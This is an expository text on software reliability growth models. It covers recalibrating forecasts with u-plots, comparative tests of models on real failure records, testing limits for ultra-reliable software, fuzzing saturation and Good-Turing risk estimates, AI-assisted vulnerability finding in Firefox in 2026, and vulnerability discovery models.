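Choosing among models doesn't help when all of them are biased. But if a system has been wrong in the same way for a long time, an analyst can measure the error and correct the next forecast for it. Littlewood and Keiller proposed doing this with the u-plot in 1984. *Recalibration* has four steps:

1. Collect the u values from the system's past forecasts, each made before its gap was observed.
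2. Draw their u-plot and join up the steps to make a continuous curve, G.
3. Let the system make its usual forecast for the next gap, Fᵢ(t).
4. Replace that forecast with the corrected one, F*ᵢ(t) = G(Fᵢ(t)).

Suppose system A now predicts a mean wait of 22 hours. By its own reckoning, the program has an even chance of failing within 15.2 hours and a 26 percent chance of failing within 6.6. But A's u-plot reaches a height of one half at 0.26, so events to which A gives a 26 percent chance have in practice been happening about half the time. The recalibrated forecast therefore gives an even chance of failure within 6.6 hours. If system B, whose predicted waits are always a quarter of A's, predicts a mean of 5.5 hours, its own even-chance point is 3.8 hours. Recalibration moves that to 6.6 hours as well. (Nobody should recalibrate from five values in practice.)

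The corrected forecast is still a genuine forecast, because G depends only on gaps that ended before the new one began. The analyst can therefore draw a new u-plot from the corrected forecasts to check whether the correction is working.

Recalibration has to correct for errors in the model's past forecasts, not errors in its fit to past data. Littlewood and Keiller had also considered a version that needs less computation, which fits the model once and calculates all the u values from that single fit. In Brocklehurst's artificial records, where she knew the true distribution of each gap, the single-fit version brought the predicted median for the 101st gap closer to the truth in only 44 percent of cases. The version that uses past forecasts did so in 70 percent of cases, and in 91 percent of the cases where the original u-plot was significantly bad. In the example where the fitted curve was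 pessimistic about the past and optimistic about the future, the single-fit version moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

Joining the steps of the u-plot produces a curve with sharp corners, and the density of the corrected forecast jumps at every corner, which causes a problem with the likelihood ratio. In Brocklehurst's simulations, the ratio favoured the corrected forecasts in only 0.2 percent of cases, even though their medians were usually closer to the truth. To fix this, P. Y. Chan replaced the joined steps with a smooth curve, which changes the predicted probabilities very little.

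### Results on real failures

In *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990), Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell showed that recalibration with Chan's smooth curve often greatly improved forecasts, as judged by either the u-plot or the likelihood ratio. Recalibration was especially useful when every model the analyst had tried was in error.

Brocklehurst's own later study covered seven real failure records, one of which spanned a single user's four years at one workstation. She applied eight established models to each record, along with eight versions of simpler methods that assume no particular formula for the failure rate. On one record, the eight simpler methods gave similar forecasts, all significantly too optimistic, so an analyst who compared only those eight would not have noticed the bias. The eight established models were also significantly biased on that record, and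 recalibration removed the significant bias from all 16.

Agreement between models does not show that they are accurate. The models are fitted to the same failure data, usually with the same estimation method, and they share assumptions such as smooth improvement and independent faults. Anything that distorts one model's predictions is likely to distort the others'. Some models are also closely related. Brocklehurst found that the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models usually gave almost the same predictions, so running both provides little more information than running one.

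One study applied 16 models to seven records, giving 112 combinations. Before recalibration, 80 percent of the combinations had a significantly bad u-plot, compared with 32 percent afterwards. The likelihood ratios often improved too. Recalibration also brought the predictions of different models closer together, which made the choice of model less important, and the simpler methods came close to the best of the established models. Littlewood now thinks that the many later models brought only very minor gains in accuracy.

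Most of the remaining failures occurred because a model's errors drifted, whereas recalibration assumes that they stay roughly the same or change slowly. On one record, the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models were reasonably accurate early on but became far too optimistic towards the end. A correction based on the whole history, including the accurate early forecasts, was too small for the later ones. Even after recalibration, both models had bias that was significant at the 1 percent level on four of the seven records. The y-plot should have revealed such drift but often did not.

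Brocklehurst tried basing the correction on a window of only the most recent 20 to 50 forecasts. This removed most of the remaining bias, but a u-plot drawn from 20 values is ragged, and the corrected forecasts became noisier. Where the full correction had already worked, the windows generally made the forecasts slightly worse. She had more success with an automatic rule that switched between systems according to their recent likelihoods. The best versions of the rule forecast about as well as the best single system on each record, even though nobody could have identified that system beforehand.

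Recalibration also can't correct a prediction that a program will never fail. If a model estimates that no faults remain, it gives a probability of zero to a failure within any period. G(0) is zero, so the recalibrated probability is also zero. Brocklehurst found this only rarely, and suggested that a user should reject such a prediction on principle and use another prediction system.

### Forecasts that later failures cannot check

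Analysts use the u-plot and the likelihood ratio to evaluate forecasts of the next failure. They could extend both to the tenth failure ahead, but they would need past forecasts made ten failures ahead, because the errors of long forecasts may differ from those of short ones. A failure record supplies fewer completed examples the further ahead the forecasts are made. Brocklehurst saw the need for such examples as a serious obstacle to recalibrating long forecasts.

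A good score during testing also applies only while the program is used as it was in testing. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) notes that papers on these models rarely discuss how well tests match customers' use. If customers use the program differently, the change will show in the u-plot only after they have met enough failures.

Estimates of the total number of faults are even harder to check. The next table shows the Jelinski-Moranda model's estimates at several points in the System 1 record, which ended with the 136th failure. Under the model's assumptions, each failure counts as a new fault.

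| Failures so far | Estimated total | Estimated still to come | Came by the end of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 96 |
| 60 | 77 | 17 | 76 |
| 80 | 99 | 19 | 56 |
| 100 | 106 | 6 | 36 |
| 120 | 133 | 13 | 16 |
| 130 | 138 | 8 | 6 |

Later failures showed that every estimate of the total number of faults except the last was too low. No failure can show that an estimate is too high, so an estimate of 1,000 faults would also have been consistent with the whole record, as long as the extra faults caused failures rarely enough.

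The likelihood ratio can't settle the matter indirectly either. In the earlier example of 100 finds, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves implied very different totals but nearly the same final failure intensities, 65 and 68 per period. If those rates held for the next ten failures and the Goel-Okumoto rate was correct, the ratio would on average favour that model by a factor of about 1.01, and chance could easily move it 15 percent in either direction.

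## How well the models have predicted across software projects

A manager starting a project has no forecasts of her own to check, so she has to judge the models by how well they predicted failures in other projects. Researchers have known since the early 1980s that the Jelinski-Moranda model, fitted by maximum likelihood, can predict extremely badly on real failure records, while some other models do quite well. Littlewood's group mostly tested forecasts of the next failure, but a manager usually has to plan weeks or months ahead.

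### Eight models on fifty records

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro (2013) tested longer forecasts in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*. They searched for failure data and found 2,100 papers, but only 19 contained usable records, covering 38 projects. They added 12 releases of two Apache open-source projects. Of the resulting 50 records, 22 came from system testing, 10 from field use and 18 from open-source software.

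The study fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each defect record and forecast the last third. The table gives the number of records on which a model both fitted the early data well and predicted the final number of defects to within 10 percent.

| Model | System test (22) | Field (10) | Open source (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 |
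| Goel-Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Yamada, effort heaviest at the start | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Generalised Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 102 of the 400 combinations succeeded, about a quarter. No model succeeded on much more than half of the records of any kind. According to the paper's summary, the Gompertz and inflection models predicted well on all the open-source data, but by the paper's own counts they succeeded on only 8 and 7 of the 18 open-source records, respectively.

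The test was also easier than it looks, because the final number includes defects that testers had already found. If they had found 80 of an eventual 100, any forecast of 10 to 30 more would pass. In the first of the four Tandem releases among the 50 records, testers had found 93 of their eventual 100 defects by week 14 of 20, so an analyst who then predicted no more would also have passed.

The Musa-Okumoto model did best on the industrial records and shared last place on the open-source ones, where it predicted too many defects. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users of open-source software are slow to react to a new release, which produces an S-shaped curve. But the open-source records also mix testing with ordinary use, so the type of project may not be the cause. Nor would a good fit have warned the analyst. Fitted to the complete records, the Musa-Okumoto curve had an R² above 0.9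 every time. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit.)

### Many fits and few forecasts

In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) collected 383,788 defect reports from 88 GitHub projects and fitted nine models to each project's data. The average R² ranged from 0.896 for the delayed S-shaped model to 0.979 for the log-logistic model, which is also S-shaped. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models both averaged about 0.93.

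These figures are less impressive than they seem, because almost any rising line fits a cumulative count well. For example, a straight line fitted to a Goel-Okumoto curve up to the point where it reaches 78 percent of its final total has an R² of 0.96, even though the line implies that discoveries will never slow down.

Mičko and colleagues made no forecasts and left prediction for later work. They mention a study of five open-source projects in which Rahmani and colleagues found that the Weibull model fitted best and predicted worst.

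Jones and Littlewood discussed the same gap in February 2025. Jones wondered whether researchers avoided comparing forecasts with outcomes because the results were not very good. Littlewood pointed him to the work on u-plots and recalibration. He also wrote that producing new models with small tweaks had become a cottage industry, and he agreed that very little failure data is public.

Littlewood was right that tests of real forecasts existed, but Jones's complaint applies to much of the later literature. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on Jones's blog, The Shape of Code, identifies the shortage of data as the central problem. Nearly all the records behind the models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and there are too few to show that any model consistently predicts better than the rest. In the later post that he sent to the list, Jones concluded that no model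 yet improves on worst-case estimates of the chance of meeting a fault in an hour of operation. He saw some hope in statistics developed for oil exploration, where companies search for fields of unknown sizes, though his blog describes the mathematics as very hard going.

### Machine learning and monthly outages

Some newer studies do test forecasts. A 2024 method by Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju predicted less accurately than the plain Goel-Okumoto curve on one of two data sets. In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, Yim (2025) forecast the monthly outages of machine-learning services with billions of users. Yim used the first of seven years of data for training and validation, then predicted each of the remaining 72 months from the months before it.

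The most elaborate forecaster was TimesFM, a neural network trained on large collections of other time series, such as page views on Wikimedia sites. Its average error was about 18 percent of a typical month's outages. That was 19 percent lower than the error from assuming that each month would repeat the last, but only 1.3 percent lower than the error of a six-month average. TimesFM had this small lead only when it was given seven months of history; with six, it did slightly worse than the average. In the last two years, when outages varied less, the best moving average beat the best version of TimesFM by 13 percent.

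Yim also forecast outages from one cause up to 12 months ahead, and the best model's errors stayed below 6 percent. That result is better, but it covers only one cause and one year. None of the forecasts came from a growth model. Yim had already rejected the simpler growth models because a constantly updated service has no fixed total of defects to estimate. An outage may also come from an operating mistake rather than a software fault.

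### The Space Shuttle's flight software

Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, reports one of the most favourable cases, in which he forecast failures in four releases of the Space Shuttle's flight software. His model resembles Goel and Okumoto's, but it estimates the curve from a chosen starting point in the record, because early failures may be a poor guide to a program that has since changed. He measured time in 30-day intervals of continuous running.

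| Release | Intervals observed | Failures so far | Predicted still to come | Reported later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 7 | 4.8 | none |
| B | 20 | 12 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 11 | 1.9 | 2 |
| D | 18 | 10 | 7.4 | 4 |

The forecasts for releases B and C were good. B's last failure came more than three and a half years of running time after the previous one. The forecasts for A and D were too high, although Schneidewind treats the true number remaining in A as unknown.

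The model's developer reports an average error of 23 percent across 18 predictions, but many of these are the same forecast in different forms. For example, the time to the next failure appears again as the time needed to reduce the remaining failures by one. Other predictions are of the total number of failures, most of which had already happened. The evidence consists of four short records, which he assessed himself.

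Still, the Shuttle software met the models' assumptions much better than most projects do. Lockheed-Martin, NASA's astronaut trainers in Houston, and staff at Cape Kennedy ran it around the clock for years, in simulated missions as well as tests, so execution time accumulated steadily and the tests resembled real use. Engineers counted only new failures, separately for each release.

The programme also had time to wait. Schneidewind's rule was to fly only when the model predicted fewer than one remaining failure and a time to the next failure longer than the mission, which typically lasted eight days. After 18 intervals, Release A met the second condition but not the first. The model predicted that it would take another 34 intervals, or nearly three years, to bring the expected number of remaining failures down to 0.6. Even then, if the number of remaining failures follows a Poisson distribution,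 there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one. The managers therefore used the model alongside inspections, reviews, and experience and judgement, which Schneidewind considered perhaps most important.

*Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) cites another success, by Currit, Dyer and Mills, on a system that failed roughly once in 5,000 test cases. Miller thought the models worked best at such moderate levels of reliability, where engineers can test for at least ten times the time they want between failures.

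### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need to be very reliable. US aviation authorities, for example, define an "extremely improbable" event as one with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Miller shows why this target is sensible using a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly up to ten hours a day for 30 years, or about 100 million hours in total. At one failure per billion hours, the fleet would have a 90 percent chance of never experiencing the failure.

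For reactor shutdown software that passed N tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability was about 3/N at 95 percent confidence. When testing is measured in hours, the upper limit at 99 percent confidence after n hours without a failure is 4.6/n failures per hour (4.6 is −ln 0.01). Lowering that limit to one failure per billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 525,000 years. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would need more than 50 years. A program that only just met the target would have a 1 percent chance of passing the test. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a failure rate about 44 times lower than the target.

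Growth models cannot use earlier failures to shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, each further tenfold increase in the estimated time to the next failure would require about 80 times as much testing. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the failures contain too little information.

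A Bayesian analyst can add other evidence through her prior, but it has to be very strong. If she begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a clean test of length t₀ the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A million hours (114 years) of testing without a failure would then give the aircraft fleet about a 1 percent chance of completing its 100 million hours without one. Miller also tries a much more confident prior, with a 99 percent chance that the program is perfect and a 1 percent chance that it contains a fault causing one failure per million hours. A million hours without a failure reduces the chance of the fault only from 1 percent to 0.37 percent. He concludes that engineers need no data if the software is good enough according to the prior, but need an enormous amount if it falls slightly short.

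Engineers can also write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours, which is within the target of one failure in a billion hours. But Knight and Leveson found by experiment that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If just one in a thousand of each version's failures coincided with a failure of any given other version, the system would fail 30 times more often than the target allows. To rule this out, engineers would have to show that joint failures are rarer than the target, which is the same problem they had with a single program.

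In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software." Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic difficulty remained after 20 years. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that judges the results. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing engineers can pay for.

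Some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable over long use, but nobody could have demonstrated their reliability statistically beforehand.

### What a manager can use the models for

The most defensible use of these models is to decide whether more testing is worth the money. The Shape of Code points out that a model fitted to test data describes how soon the same kind of testing will find another fault, which is what this decision requires. To estimate how often customers will see failures, a manager also needs tests that resemble how customers use the program, or a measured conversion factor like Hewlett-Packard's.

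A manager can use the models to estimate how many new defects will need repair in the coming weeks and assign programmers to fix them. Miller thought even imprecise estimates were useful for this planning, but they can differ widely. A straight line and a Musa-Okumoto curve both matched his artificial failure data, and for the next period of the same length the line predicted 50 failures and the curve predicted 27.

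A manager deciding whether to release software can use a forecast as one indication among several, as Wood did at Tandem. She should check several models against her own project's failures and also look for other evidence about the code. The National Academies panel reports that measures such as code complexity, test coverage and how often developers change the code have predicted code quality effectively.

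The required reliability determines whether statistical testing is practical. By Miller's rule of thumb, a payroll program that should run 100 hours between failures needs at least 1,000 hours of realistic testing, which one computer can complete in six weeks.

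## When discoveries dry up because the testing method is exhausted

The payroll manager may learn from six weeks of realistic testing how often her program fails. But if the discovery curve flattens during those weeks, she can't conclude that few faults remain, because the curve levels off at the number of faults the testing method can find.

In Miller's formula, each fault's rate λᵢ depends on both the fault and the testing method. If method A never supplies the input that triggers a fault, the fault's rate under A is zero, so it adds 1 − e⁰ = 0 to the number of faults A is expected to find, however long the test runs. A very rare fault, by contrast, would eventually turn up if testers kept using A.

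Suppose a program contains 500 faults. Method A can find only 100 of them, each at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Only method B can find the other 400, also at 0.01 per hour each. After 200 hours, A has found about 86 faults, and a fitted Goel-Okumoto curve estimates the total at 100, with 95 percent limits of roughly 90 and 125. After 400 hours, A has found 98, and the limits have narrowed to about 98 and 104. A's 100 faults satisfy every assumption of the model, so the curve fits well and its forecasts of A's next find would pass the u-plot. The curve predicts about one more find in the next 100 hours, but testers who switched to B would find about 253 faults in that time.

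The estimate of failure intensity may also be badly wrong, depending on how customers use the program. A's last results imply one failure every 55 hours. If customers' inputs resemble A's, they will see failures at that rate, and the other 400 faults will matter only if an attacker tries B. If their inputs resemble B's, the program will fail about four times an hour.

### Old tests, unvisited code and unnoticed failures

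Of all testing methods, a fixed set of tests stops finding new faults soonest. Once programmers have repaired every fault that a set of 2,000 tests exposes, all 2,000 pass and will keep passing until somebody changes the code. Even a large set can leave parts of the program untested. If a payroll program's tests never produce a year-end tax statement, they will not expose faults in the code that produces it, no matter how many ordinary pay runs they include.

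Tests can also trigger a fault without anyone noticing the failure. An automatic test that checks only for crashes will pass a payroll program that pays everybody a dollar too little. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Cadar (2020) describe a partial remedy called sanitizers. These tools add checks to a program so that it reports errors that would otherwise do damage unnoticed. Adding a sanitizer can make a flat discovery curve rise again, even with the same inputs.

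Software testers have known for decades that each method of finding bugs leaves behind the ones it can't find. Boris Beizer, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, called this the pesticide paradox, because a pesticide likewise leaves behind the insects that resist it. In the 1990s Joseph Horgan and Aditya Mathur used the term *saturation* for the period when a method has stopped finding new bugs. They warned that reliability estimates keep improving during this period, because hours without failures accumulate while the program stays the same.

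### Fuzzing and the cost of each new find

Fuzzing means automatically running a program on generated inputs. It suits the study of saturation because a computer can repeat the same campaign many times and record every input. By 2020, Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser that way.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries increase with computing power, using two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Both fuzzers alter existing inputs at random and keep any that reach new code as starting points for further changes. Böhme and Falk simulated additional machines by rescaling the recorded times, treating two hours on one machine as one hour on two, which assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly. Each doubling of the number of machines brought roughly the same number of additional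 discoveries, so each new vulnerability required a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before. In practice it would require even more, since real machines share discoveries imperfectly.

Their explanation starts from the expected number of faults found after n inputs:

S(n) = Σ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

where pᵢ is the probability that one input triggers fault i. This is Miller's formula with inputs in place of hours. Böhme and Falk simulated it with probabilities spread evenly over 32 halvings, down to about one in four billion. With 1,000 faults, each halving contains about 31 of them, and each doubling of the inputs brings about 31 new finds. It is the pattern behind Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve, cut off at the rare end.

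Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs, then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five more critical ones in a month. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month would need about 250 million machines to find another five. This estimate is less reassuring because the attacker can use a different fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner who commented on the results, objected that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better ways of altering inputs can reduce the computing effort by orders of magnitude.

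An exhausted fuzzer won't find another fault however many inputs it runs, whereas a fuzzer that needs more and more inputs per fault will find the next one if it runs enough of them. Böhme and Falk acknowledge in a footnote that a fuzzer may have no chance of generating some inputs, but their main results provide little evidence about exhaustion because they left out programs on which the fuzzer saturated within minutes. They also discarded the starting inputs that many projects supply, because with those inputs the fuzzer often stopped discovering new program behaviour almost at once.

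Some saturation still occurred. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, which reads structured text files, coverage unexpectedly sped up. Böhme and Falk ran that campaign for three months and found two straight stretches with different slopes, so a forecast based only on the first would have been wrong about the second.

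### Estimating risk from faults seen only once

Researchers who run fuzzers now usually leave the faults in place during a campaign, so the same ones turn up repeatedly. In an example from Shape of Code (2023), eight fuzzers ran on one program, most of them more than 1,500 times, and found 77 distinct faults. Repeats waste computer time, but they make it possible to estimate the number of undiscovered faults without relying on the shape of a curve.

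Let f₁ be the number of faults that exactly one of the n inputs so far has triggered. The probability that the next input will trigger a fault nobody has seen is then about

f₁/n

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input reveals a new fault is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once in n inputs. If pᵢ is the probability that an input triggers fault i, the expected value of f₁ is Σnpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the probability of finding a new fault on the next input is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Dividing the first sum by n gives almost exactly the second, regardless of how many faults there are or how their probabilities vary. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes how the STADS framework, which treats program behaviours as species to be discovered, brought this reasoning to fuzzing. Later work used it to estimate the *residual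 risk* of stopping a campaign early.

Suppose method A runs 1,000 inputs an hour and each of its faults has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being triggered by any one input. After 400,000 inputs, the expected number of faults seen exactly once is 7.3. Dividing 7.3 by 400,000 gives an estimate of one new fault in about 55,000 inputs, which is correct for A. For method B the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 200, because one in every 250 of B's inputs would trigger a fault that A has never shown. The formula's probabilities apply only to the generator that produced the inputs, and A's past output contains no information about B's probabilities.

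Repeats also give a minimum for the number of unseen faults, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of faults seen exactly twice. In the example f₂ is about 15, which gives two unseen faults. This figure also omits B's 400 faults. Both calculations require repeats. If programmers repair every fault at its first failure, each fault appears only once, and f₁/n is just the average rate of finds so far.

Even a single fuzzer may not stay the same method for long if it builds on its own discoveries, because the probabilities of generating different inputs change as it runs. If a lucky input opens up a new region of code, an estimate made from earlier inputs will have been too low. Engineers would also like to compare the code a fuzzer has covered with the code it could ever cover. Nobody can determine that total by analysing a real program, so engineers estimate it with formulas that ecologists devised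 for counting species. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing whether these estimators are reliable enough for deciding when to stop fuzzing.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had fuzzed and reviewed its code for many years before language models provided a new way to test it. A model can read source code, guess what might go wrong, then write and run a test to check.

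In early 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws. In two weeks they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 bugs were fixed in total, so most of the reports were about ordinary defects. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) dates the 22 fixes to Firefox 148 and announces that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

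Counting entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, would understate how many bugs Mozilla found, because Mozilla at that time grouped its internal finds into shared entries. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox 150 had three such entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found by other means. Of the 271, 180 were of high severity, about 13 times the earlier 14, so less severe bugs don't account for the jump.

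Mozilla also breaks down all the security bugs it fixed in April. It gives the three middle rows only as rough thirds of 111.

| How the bug came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Same search system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |
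| Total | 423 |

Opus 4.6 could still find more vulnerabilities after its first 22, so the counts of 22 and 271 can't be read as the limits of two methods like A and B. After those first reports, Mozilla built its own system for directing models at the code, file by file and on many machines at once. It began by running Opus 4.6 on this system and found what it calls an impressive number of further vulnerabilities. Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and better ways of using them, but it has not published a comparison that holds either one fixed. The effort also differed, and nobody has published a curve of vulnerabilities found against hours of computing for either model.

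The evidence against fuzzing is stronger, because it had plainly missed a large part of the fault population. Mozilla lists a bug that was 15 years old, another that was 20, and one in code that fuzzers inside and outside the company had tested extensively. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* says that some minor finds in the first batch overlapped with what fuzzers usually catch, while others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. Fuzzing was still finding bugs, however. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources through 2025, so there was no flat curve to misread as a sign that few bugs remained. A forecaster who extended that steady rate would have underestimated April's fixes by a factor of about 17.

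Mozilla concluded in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. It argued that Mythos Preview could find every category of vulnerability that human experts find, and had found none that an expert could not have found. This is evidence about kinds of flaw, but a method can find examples of every kind and still miss most of the individual flaws. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the latent bugs.

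By November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), a model from another company, OpenAI, had found 81 more flaws, which Mozilla rated as high severity. Some may be in code written after April, and others may be in files that Mozilla had not finished scanning, so the 81 don't measure what Mythos Preview could not find. No one can extend the series from published advisories either. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now issues a separate advisory for each internally found memory bug, and they warn that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 fixes in one release, but part of the difference from earlier releases may come from this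 change in how Mozilla issues advisories.

### Telling an exhausted method from an exhausted fault population

More data from the same method can't settle the question, but a second method can help, especially if testers record which faults both methods find. Suppose A finds 98 faults and an unrelated method finds 60, including 12 that A also found. The second method has found 12/98 of A's faults, or about an eighth. If it has found the same share of all the faults, the total is 60 × 98/12, or 490. In the example of A and B, the overlap would be zero and the estimate infinite, which is at least a clear warning.

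The calculation assumes that faults that are easy for one method to find are no easier than other faults for the second method. Usually some faults are easy for both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two fuzzers with the same limitations could find nearly all the same faults and both miss the 400. Repairs are also a problem, because a second method can't find a fault that has already been fixed. Mozilla could avoid this by running a newer model on the last Firefox version before the 22 fixes and counting how many of the 22 faults it finds.

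Even that test could mislead, since a newer model's training data may include descriptions of the fixes. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox vulnerabilities, but Ben Asher and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from memory, so they turned to the current version of Firefox.

Planted faults offer a more direct check. If testers find 45 of 50 faults that a colleague has hidden in the program, they have probably found about 90 percent of the real faults that resemble the hidden ones. The estimate depends on that resemblance, and a colleague who copies faults from A's past results will plant faults that A can reach. Benchmarks with known vulnerabilities, such as *Magma* (2020), test fuzzers in the same way. Böhme and Falk used an older set of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. One of their fuzzers found the flaw in one program within 20 seconds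 in all 20 runs, but it never found the flaws in two others, and its runs alone would have given no sign that those flaws existed.

New testers are useful for the same reason, provided they bring their own habits and tools. Before they start, the manager should write down how many faults the fitted curve predicts for their first week. If it predicts one and they find 30, the program still had faults that the old method was missing. If they find none, she has learned only that two methods have stopped finding faults. Her confidence that few remain should depend on how different the methods were and how hard the new testers tried.

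A record of failed attempts is more informative than a lack of discoveries alone. Outside researchers had previously shown Mozilla several ways to escape Firefox's protective sandbox, all of which relied on one weakness in its design. Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing the flaws one at a time. In the logs of the 2026 searches, its engineers saw that the models tried that route many times and failed because of the change. Mozilla therefore has evidence that the models searched for this one class of flaw, and can explain why they found none.

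## Models of security vulnerability discovery

Mozilla could read the logs of its own searches for flaws, but outsiders usually have only a dated public list of a product's vulnerabilities. A *vulnerability discovery model* is a growth curve fitted to those dates. Most of the formulas come from reliability growth models, but people discover security flaws differently from ordinary faults.

Normal use seldom triggers a vulnerability, so most discoveries come from people who search for them and choose where to look. Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, argue that finding a flaw in a popular product brings more reward, so the effort put into searching a product rises and falls with its market share.

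Hardly anyone records how much effort goes into searching for vulnerabilities. In 2014 the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, drew attention to a project that few people had been examining. By the end of 2016 the monthly number of code changes had tripled, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has searched much.

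The dates are also unreliable because they usually show when a flaw was published, which may be long after its discovery. An attacker who finds a flaw may never publish it. Flaws often appear in batches, which violates the assumption that events are independent. Finally, successive versions of a product share code, so a flaw found in version 5 may have been there since version 2, and the analyst has to decide which version's curve it belongs on.

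### Anderson, Rescorla and the logistic curve

Let Ω(t) be the number of vulnerabilities found by time t after release, and ω(t) the rate of finds at that moment. The security researcher Ross Anderson proposed in 2002 that the rate falls in inverse proportion to time:

ω(t) = k/(γt)

Here k is a constant, and γ (gamma) allows for users being less efficient than the developers' own testers at provoking failures. Adding up the finds gives

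Ω(t) = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

where C is another constant. Each doubling of the time since release brings the same number of new finds. Anderson reached the formula by an analogy with thermodynamics, which first gave him an upper limit on the failure rate, much like Bishop and Bloomfield's N/(et). He then assumed that real software stays close to the limit. The formula fails near the release date, where the rate is infinite and the number of finds is negative until t reaches 1/C.

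Anderson also argued that a large supply of rare flaws favours attackers. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws and a month of searching has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given flaw. An attacker who searches for a month will find one on average. Defenders who search for ten months will find about ten, so there is a 99 percent chance that they have missed the one the attacker found.

Eric Rescorla tried two simple trends. His linear model is

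ω(t) = K + st

where K is the rate at release and s is the change in the rate per unit of time. If s is negative, the rate reaches zero at time −K/s and the model is meaningless after that. If s is zero or positive, the finds never run out. His exponential model is Goel and Okumoto's curve, with N for the total and λ for the rate at which each remaining flaw comes to light:

ω(t) = Nλe^(−λt)

Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model tries to include changes in attention. The rate of finds is

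dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

B is the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find, so B − Ω is the number still to come. The factor AΩ represents the growing attention that a product receives as it gains users. Since nobody measures attention directly, the model uses the number of flaws found so far in its place, and the constant A sets the pace. The solution is

Ω(t) = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where C fixes the starting point. At release Ω equals B/(BC + 1), which has to be more than zero, because with no finds at all the rate would stay at zero for ever.

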